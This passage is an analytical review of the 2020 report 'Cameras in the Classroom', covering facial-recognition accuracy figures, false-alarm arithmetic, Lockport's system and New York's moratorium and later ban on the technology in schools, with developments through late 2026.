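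### Predictive policing and fingerprints

Predictive policing software forecasts crime from past police records. In a study of 13 police departments, nine had trained their models on data from periods when they were under sanction for illegal practices (p. 61). The software can then send officers back to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests and generate more of the same data.

The parallel with face matching is only partial. The matching software learns from photographs, so a school's unfair suspensions can't distort how it compares two faces, but they can affect whom the school puts on its watchlist. If staff then watch those pupils more closely and catch them more often, the school will have created its own feedback loop, whatever software it buys.

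Fingerprint examination is a better guide to what happens after the software suggests a match, because a person has to confirm the match. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.17% to 4.2% of the pairs they studied, and the same examiner sometimes reached a different conclusion about the same print (p. 59). Knowing that a suspect had confessed could also influence their conclusions. Galligan and colleagues conclude that human review of face matches will add its own errors and bias.

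The authors also report a case in which review seems to have helped. South Wales Police said that their system had falsely identified over 2,000 people, but that officers had arrested none of them while making more than 450 arrests (p. 60). The authors rightly point out that the police control these statistics, and that a false match can bring someone into contact with an officer even without an arrest.

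More recent evidence mostly supports their doubts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that a human check isn't enough, because the software is often more accurate than the person checking it and makes its mistakes on the hard cases. Grother also rates software far above people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired or untrained, but says people may do better with faces they know well. A teacher could therefore quickly dismiss a false alert about one of her own pupils, while a receptionist comparing an unfamiliar visitor with a watchlist photograph wouldn't have that advantage.

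### The accuracy figures

One of the report's most striking numbers comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested software that guesses a person's gender and found error rates about 40 times higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Such software doesn't compare a face with stored faces, so it can't make a false match. Galligan and colleagues describe the study correctly on p. 57, but on p. 31 they cite it as evidence about identifying people.

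The other number is that facial recognition misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men (p. 31). It comes from a press description of *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST's study of 189 algorithms from 99 developers (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). The figure refers to false positives in one-to-one matching by the algorithms with the widest gaps, and other algorithms had much smaller gaps. It doesn't mean that a typical school camera would wrongly flag Black pupils 100 times as often as white pupils.

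These results are seven years old, and the software has improved greatly. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery of 12 million other people, and algorithms picked it out from a full-profile photograph taken ten years later. The Federation of American Scientists puts the error rate at about 1 in 1,000 in controlled conditions, and says error rates in some evaluations have halved roughly every two years. It adds that accuracy is much lower for surveillance images of people who aren't cooperating, which is what a camera in a school corridor usually records.

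Large differences between groups remain in some products. Grother reports that a 2023 algorithm, at a single threshold, wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 but about 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, an 80-fold gap. An algorithm can therefore have a low average error rate and still have a high one for teenage girls from one part of the world. The 80-fold figure isn't an estimate for American schools, because the test grouped people by country of birth and the gap varies widely between algorithms.

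Schools are a bad setting for such an algorithm. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that group differences grow in one-to-many searches when both the stored faces and the people scanned include the affected group. When the software searches a database of pupils, it compares teenagers with other teenagers, many from the same communities and some of them siblings or twins. A short watchlist of banned adults should produce fewer false matches, because the software is less likely to confuse people of different ages.

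Children are on Grother's 2026 list of the main remaining sources of error, along with very poor images, long-term ageing and injury. When one algorithm searched for people ten years after they had enrolled as young teenagers, it missed 15.5% of the females and 22.3% of the males. Some algorithms did much better. Ten years is longer than most pupils spend at one school, so these figures would apply mainly to a watchlist that includes former pupils. They don't establish the report's claim that facial recognition works badly once a child's photograph is more than a year old (p. 58), but they show why a school should keep taking new photographs.

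Researchers are still working on the problem. *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data* (2026) tests whether adding artificial images to the training data helps software recognize children as they grow. *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026) follows children who are mostly too young for school. NIST also warns that a camera at the wrong height for a very short person captures the face at an angle, which makes the software miss more true matches, so an entrance camera set up for adults could easily fail with seven-year-olds.

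Vendors don't always explain these errors well. Galligan and colleagues expected them to advertise accuracy figures for adults (p. 58), but SAFR's *Does face recognition accuracy vary with age?* tells customers that errors increase with younger faces. However, it presents a NIST graph of missed matches as evidence that false matches are more common, so a school administrator who relied on this page would prepare for the wrong kind of error.

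### How many false alarms?

Suppose a school's cameras make 4,000 scans a day, and 0.1% of scans of people who aren't on the watchlist set off a false alarm. Almost nobody scanned is on the watchlist, so the school gets about 4 false alarms a day, or 720 in a 180-day year. If one person on the watchlist turns up during that year and the software flags him, only 1 of the year's 721 alerts is correct.

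With a false positive rate ten times lower, there are 72 false alarms a year, or about two a week, and 1 alert in 73 is correct. Good software can achieve this. With a watchlist of 100 faces, it requires a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, which Grother uses in an example about a casino. Two false alarms a week would not make a system "potentially unusable", the outcome the report warns of (p. 58), but staff would still have to treat each alert as probably wrong, which is hard when it seems to show a dangerous person at the door.

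The false alarms wouldn't be spread evenly, either. If a quarter of the people scanned had a false positive rate ten times everyone else's, they would account for about 77% of the false alarms, whether the total was 720 or 72. NIST also attributes false positives mainly to real similarity between faces, so a pupil who looks like somebody on the watchlist could set off the alarm repeatedly. Raising the match threshold would help that pupil, but the system would then miss more true matches.

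Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in its shops from 2012 to 2020. The system flagged customers as shoplifters, and staff confronted them and sometimes made them leave. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The Federation of American Scientists blames poor photographs and badly trained employees as well as the software. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years, noting that false positives were more common in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Rite Aid's system is a closer analogue for a school watchlist than the breathalyzer, and it supports the report's prediction about inaccuracy better than any of the eleven cases. Galligan and colleagues could not have used the regulators' findings, which came out in 2023.

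### Would perfect accuracy be worse?

Galligan and colleagues argue that perfectly accurate software could do even more damage "in the ways described above" (p. 12), presumably meaning surveillance, unfair punishment and trade in data. They are partly right. Better matching would let a school track its pupils more completely and would make the records more useful to the police or a buyer. It would also find the people on an unfair watchlist more reliably, without making the list any fairer.

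But perfect software would also end false alarms and remove the difference in error rates between Black and white pupils, and no child would go without lunch because a scanner failed to recognize her. Total harm would rise only if the additional tracking did more harm than these improvements prevented, and the report doesn't compare the two.

Whether greater accuracy is good probably depends on how the school uses the system. If it checks visitors against a list of ten banned adults and deletes every other scan immediately, greater accuracy makes it better in almost every respect, and the main remaining objection is that everyone has to be scanned. But if it keeps an archive that lets staff look up where any pupil went last Tuesday, each improvement in accuracy makes it more intrusive, and a pupil loses the protection of being able to say that the computer might have mistaken her for someone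 else.

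## What did the report recommend, and what happened afterwards?

Galligan and colleagues called for a ban on facial recognition in schools (p. 85). They expected some places to adopt it anyway, so they added 15 fallback measures (pp. 86–91).

### If a ban fails

"Cameras in the Classroom" recommended that national governments first impose a moratorium on all school uses of facial recognition, lasting until an advisory committee had finished its work and new rules were in force. The authors expected this to take five years. Teachers, parents and high school pupils would sit on the committee alongside experts in technology, law, race and child psychology. Vendors could testify but not be members. The report also recommended that countries without a comprehensive privacy law pass one like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and that a federal agency set accuracy thresholds,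 the error rates at which a system counts as unusable (pp. 86–88).

"Cameras in the Classroom" recommends that, if there is no national framework, each state set up its own committee and halt adoption of facial recognition until the committee issues guidance. It also recommends that states create technology offices to advise schools and make sure they train their staff (p. 88).

The other nine measures are for schools and districts (pp. 89–91). A school should not buy facial recognition if anything else would meet the same goal. If it does buy a system, it should first evaluate the product and write a plan that includes a way to appeal. It should avoid products that use pupils' social media accounts, explain the system to families, and not use it to police pupils' behaviour. It should delete pupils' data at the end of each academic year, or when a pupil leaves, if sooner. Each school should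 employ at least one person to run the system. The school should begin with a pilot and judge it by criteria set beforehand, including safety, false matches, the effect on pupils and families, and cost. The vendor's first contract would end with the pilot, which makes it easier for the school to drop the system.

This list could weaken the ban, because a district that wants cameras could adopt the cheaper measures and say it had followed expert advice. But a school that followed all of them would rarely install facial recognition. The first school measure almost rules it out for attendance and payment, because paper registers and lunch cards already work. Many schools also couldn't afford the extra employee. The list is also useful because administrators have had little other guidance. Biometric Update's *Safety, privacy professionals caution against facial recognition in US schools* made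 this point even after New York had banned the technology.

Some of the measures don't fit the argument behind them. The authors say schools that break the rule against policing behaviour should demand much higher accuracy and offer appeals (p. 90), yet they also think constant surveillance harms pupils even when the software is right. Yearly deletion would still let a school keep months of records of where each pupil went, which is long enough to misuse them. The pilot is supposed to measure whether the campus became safer, although the authors argue that shootings are too rare for anyone to tell (p. 64). A pilot could at least count false matches and costs, which might be enough to end it.

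### The law in 2020

The report's survey of existing policy (pp. 69–78) covers bans and moratoria, consent rules, data security, limits on particular uses, and oversight. Galligan and colleagues found no country with a law specifically on facial recognition, and no policy anywhere specifically on its use in schools.

This made American schools look less regulated than they were. The survey itself lists eight cities and towns in California and Massachusetts, including San Francisco and Boston, that had banned facial recognition by government agencies (p. 70). The AI Now Institute's *Regulating Biometrics* points out that such bans also cover public schools. Florida, Illinois and North Carolina had student privacy laws that banned or restricted collecting biometric data, according to Student Privacy Compass' *New York Hits Pause on Biometric Technology in Schools*.

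The report contradicts itself about fines in Europe. Its introduction says that schools in France and Sweden "were fined" (p. 22), but a fuller account later in the report mentions only one fine, which Sweden's data protection regulator imposed on the municipality of Skellefteå for using facial recognition to track attendance. In France, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net sued over trials in Nice and Marseille. The administrative court in Marseille found that the trials broke the GDPR because pupils could not freely consent and the data collection was disproportionate (p. 77).

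Galligan and colleagues take these decisions as a precedent for prohibiting facial recognition in schools altogether. The Swedish decision doesn't go that far, because the regulator objected that schools could take attendance in a less intrusive way, which leaves open any use that has no easy substitute. The French court's point about consent is broader, since it could apply whatever the cameras are for.

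### Reception and the case for cameras

Early coverage repeated the call for a ban but sometimes blurred the reason for it. THE Journal's *Study Recommends Total Ban on Facial Recognition in Schools* (2020) said the project had found that the technology "isn't ready for prime time". Someone who read only that might decide to wait for better software, which the authors don't recommend. Biometric Update's *5 reasons why biometric face scanning in schools should be banned* was closer to the report's reasoning because it listed all five predictions. Three years later, K-12 Dive wrote that the study had concluded that the technology is racist and inaccurate, presenting forecasts about schools as established facts.

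Fight for the Future, the digital rights group Evan Greer belongs to, was already trying to keep facial recognition off college campuses, and the Michigan team had used the group's material for its map of state laws (p. 82). The press list on University of Michigan STPP's *Facial Recognition in Schools* includes later articles urging Miguel Cardona, Joe Biden's nominee for education secretary, to keep the technology out of schools, and calling for reform of the federal student privacy law.

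Administrators who wanted the cameras mostly had school shootings in mind. Joseph Reilly, a consultant who has worked on more than 100 New York districts' applications for technology grants, told New York Focus that every superintendent he speaks to wonders whether they have done everything they can to keep children safe. That worry is understandable, but it doesn't show that facial recognition would help. Lieberman (2020) reports in *New York Banned Facial Recognition in Schools. Will Other States Follow?* that several executives at companies that sell security products to schools told CNET they didn't expect their products to prevent shootings. In research that New York's technology office later cited, 70% of school shooters between 1980 and 2019 were current students. A watchlist would stop such a student only if staff already knew he was a threat.

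Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade group, makes the narrower argument that schools want to screen visitors, not monitor pupils (Foss, 2023, *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings*). The Michigan report is less able to counter this, because most of its evidence about schools is about how pupils are treated. But some of the software that New York schools were buying could search recordings for anyone, so Parker's description doesn't fit every system.

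In criticizing a New York State study for relying on outdated research, Parker also called racial and other demographic differences in error rates "mostly a solved problem". He may be right about some algorithms, but NIST's tests of one from 2023 still showed an 80-fold gap between two groups. His complaint about outdated research also applies to the accuracy figures in *Cameras in the Classroom*.

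### Lockport

New York's dispute began in Lockport, a school district in the west of the state. The district spent $1.4 million from a state technology fund on a system from SN Technologies, a Canadian company. The system compared faces from 300 cameras with a list of people barred from school property, and officials said it could keep out sex offenders and suspended pupils. The state let the district switch it on in January 2020, but one condition, according to Time, was that no pupils be on the list, so the system could not be used to keep out suspended pupils.

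The company acknowledged that its algorithm misidentified Black men twice as often as white men, and Black women ten times as often. *This Company Sold Schools Facial Recognition Tech It Knew Was Racist*, written by McCormack and Coyle for the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), reports that an independent audit found worse results. In the audit, the algorithm misidentified Black men four times as often as white men and, according to New York Focus, Black women 16 times as often.

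The effect of ratios like these depends on the error rate they multiply. In a NIST test on police mugshots, the baseline for white men was one false match in 10,000, according to the Buffalo public broadcaster BTPM (2020). If a school used that setting with 100 people on its watchlist, a white man would have about a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm when he walked in, and a Black woman, at 16 times his rate per comparison, would have about a 15% chance. A stricter threshold would reduce both figures, but the system would miss more true matches.

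The system also looked for weapons, and it mistook objects such as broom handles for guns, according to emails between the district and SN Technologies reported in Vice's *Facial recognition company lied to school district about its racist tech*. The company strongly disputed Vice's claim that it had misled the district. Lockport's superintendent, Michelle Bradley, said the general concerns about the software did not apply to how her district used it.

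Lockport stopped using the system later in 2020, and the pandemic disrupted most of the months it was in use. The records therefore contain a good deal about the product and its purchase, but very little about how being monitored by it affects pupils.

### The moratorium

Most of the political decisions in New York came before the Michigan report. The State Assembly passed a bill for a moratorium in 2019, and more than 100 organisations supported it, according to the ACLU's *NYCLU Sues New York State Education Department over Approval of Facial Recognition*. In May 2020 the state stopped approving grants for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *New York State halts funding for biometric facial recognition system in schools*. The NYCLU sued over Lockport in June. By 22 July both houses had passed the bill (p. 78), nearly three weeks before *Cameras in the Classroom* came out.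 Governor Andrew Cuomo signed it on 22 December. The report can't have influenced those votes. It could have influenced Cuomo, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

The law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools*, barred schools from buying or using almost any biometric technology, including facial, fingerprint and voice recognition, until July 2022 or until the state education commissioner authorized it, whichever came later. Before the commissioner could authorize any, the state's technology office had to hold public hearings and publish a study of twelve topics, including error rates by race and age, value for security, cost, and sharing data with the police. The law closely resembles the Michigan team's fallback recommendation for states, a halt until a committee has given guidance, but New York's legislators drafted it independently.

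The state did not enforce the moratorium well. Miguel and Schwarz report in *NY is Ignoring the Ban on Facial Recognition in Schools* that over about two years, the board that awards the technology grants approved at least 16 proposals with products from Avigilon, a camera company. The board also approved systems from another company, Verkada, for two districts, which Biometric Update's *New York school districts plan facial recognition security despite ban* names as Locust Valley and Thousand Islands. One version of Avigilon's software openly included facial recognition. Another had a tool called Appearance Search, which uses details of a person's face and body to find them across many recordings, even after a change of clothes.

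Both vendors had at times denied that such tools were facial recognition. The NYCLU argues that the law covers them anyway, and its reading is plausible, because the law defines biometric technology as any automated tool that "assists in verifying a person's identity". Perversely, the moratorium kept a system in Lockport switched off even though its watchlist excluded pupils, while the state paid for software that could trace a pupil through the building. However, the superintendent of one district, Otselic Valley, told New York Focus that her school hadn't needed the search function. Reilly said that officials had rejected some applications because of the moratorium, but by early 2023 the state had not audited what schools were running.

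According to Miguel and Schwarz, Verkada turned off its people-search features by default in Illinois and Texas but not in New York. Illinois lets individuals sue over misuse of their biometric data (p. 72), and a vendor may well fear such lawsuits more than New York's moratorium, since nobody checks compliance.

The public consultation was also limited. New York Focus could identify only an online form and a virtual hearing that lasted 24 minutes. The technology office said it had met all legal requirements. Jim Shultz, a Lockport parent who had joined the lawsuit and was probably the state's best-known critic of the cameras, said nobody had contacted him.

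### New York's study and ban

The technology office published its study on 7 August 2023. It concluded that the risks of facial recognition in schools "may outweigh the benefits", and found little real-world evidence that the technology prevents violence. It left some room for exceptions. Foss reports that safety concerns might justify screening visitors, and according to Biometric Update's *Support for biometrics soft in New York schools*, one-to-one matching might help young children who struggle with passwords to unlock a laptop. Most respondents to the office's public survey could not name any use of biometrics that schools should have.

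The study cited *Cameras in the Classroom* and, according to STPP, drew on its finding that facial recognition would normalize constant surveillance, as CCTV had in Britain. That prediction has not been tested.

On 27 September 2023, Betty Rosa, New York's education commissioner, signed an order that forbids every school in the state to buy or use facial recognition "unless and until" a commissioner issues a new order (New York State Education Department, 2023). On its page, STPP wrongly attributes the ban to the state legislature and describes it as a response to the study. Prothero (2023), in *Does Facial Recognition Technology Make Schools Safer?*, correctly credits the state education department but calls the ban permanent, which is too strong because a new order could end it.

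The legislature still deserves some of the credit, because under its 2020 law facial recognition would have remained illegal if Rosa had done nothing. Her order changed the rest of the law by letting districts decide for themselves about fingerprints and other biometrics. WAMC's *New York State bans facial recognition technology in schools* (2023) describes her order as giving schools more freedom. Rosa did not adopt the possible exceptions for visitors and laptops.

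Her order relies on the state's study and does not name the Michigan report. Its reasons are that the technology may have higher error rates for some groups, that schools can use it without parents' consent, and that evidence that it prevents violence is lacking. Many other researchers and campaigners, especially the NYCLU, had made the same points. The documented influence of *Cameras in the Classroom* is therefore a citation in the state's study, which led to the order, and there is no good reason to think New York would have decided differently without the report.

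"Cameras in the Classroom" also makes a different case for a ban from Rosa's, because it objects to facial recognition even if the technology works. Rosa wrote that the benefits did not outweigh the concerns "at this time", and Robert Vecchio, who heads an association of Long Island school boards, told Newsday that he would be cautious "until the technology improves". Better software and a few documented successes could undo a ban based on those grounds.

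### Late 2026

New York's ban is still in force, but only as an order that the commissioner could replace. In June 2025 the State Senate passed a bill to write the ban into law, according to Plural Policy's *S 3827* (2025), and on 1 June 2026 it passed a new version by 38 votes to 22. LegiScan's *NY S09643* (2026) lists the new version as pending in the Assembly's education committee. That bill would remove the expiry clause and the commissioner's power to authorize the technology, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026). It would also restore the prohibition on most other biometrics, which the present ban does not cover, but pupils and staff could still log in to devices with a fingerprint.

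Enforcement is less certain. Rosa's order requires schools that bought facial recognition with the state's technology grants before the moratorium to stop using it and certify that they have stopped. Enforcement therefore depends largely on schools telling the truth and knowing what their cameras can do. Vendors can add features through software updates, so a school might acquire facial recognition without deciding to buy it.

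Elsewhere the technology has spread. *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, published by the campaign group Privacy International on 9 November 2026, describes a Texas district with facial recognition at 32 entrances. Some Michigan schools also have it, according to the headline of a Michigan Public story on STPP's press list. The United States never adopted the national moratorium that *Cameras in the Classroom* proposed, which would have run until about 2025.

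The largest scheme on the map is in the Indian state of Karnataka, which plans to use facial recognition to take attendance in more than 52,000 schools. The system will connect to a database that verifies who receives free midday meals, so Privacy International concludes that a child's lunch will depend on a face scan. Galligan and colleagues had warned of this kind of exclusion, based on evidence from Aadhaar.

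Privacy International also cites reports of facial recognition in nearly 1,000 schools in China and more than 60 institutions in Russia. China's education ministry had promised in 2019 to "curb and regulate" the technology in schools (p. 77). In Serbia, investigators searching procurement records found school cameras capable of facial recognition, though that doesn't mean anyone has turned the feature on. The map is a collection of known examples to which the public can contribute, so it can't show what share of schools use the technology or how fast that share is growing.

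In November 2024, after a submission from Privacy International, the United Nations special rapporteur on the right to education also urged states to ban facial recognition from educational institutions. The rapporteur's recommendations do not bind governments.
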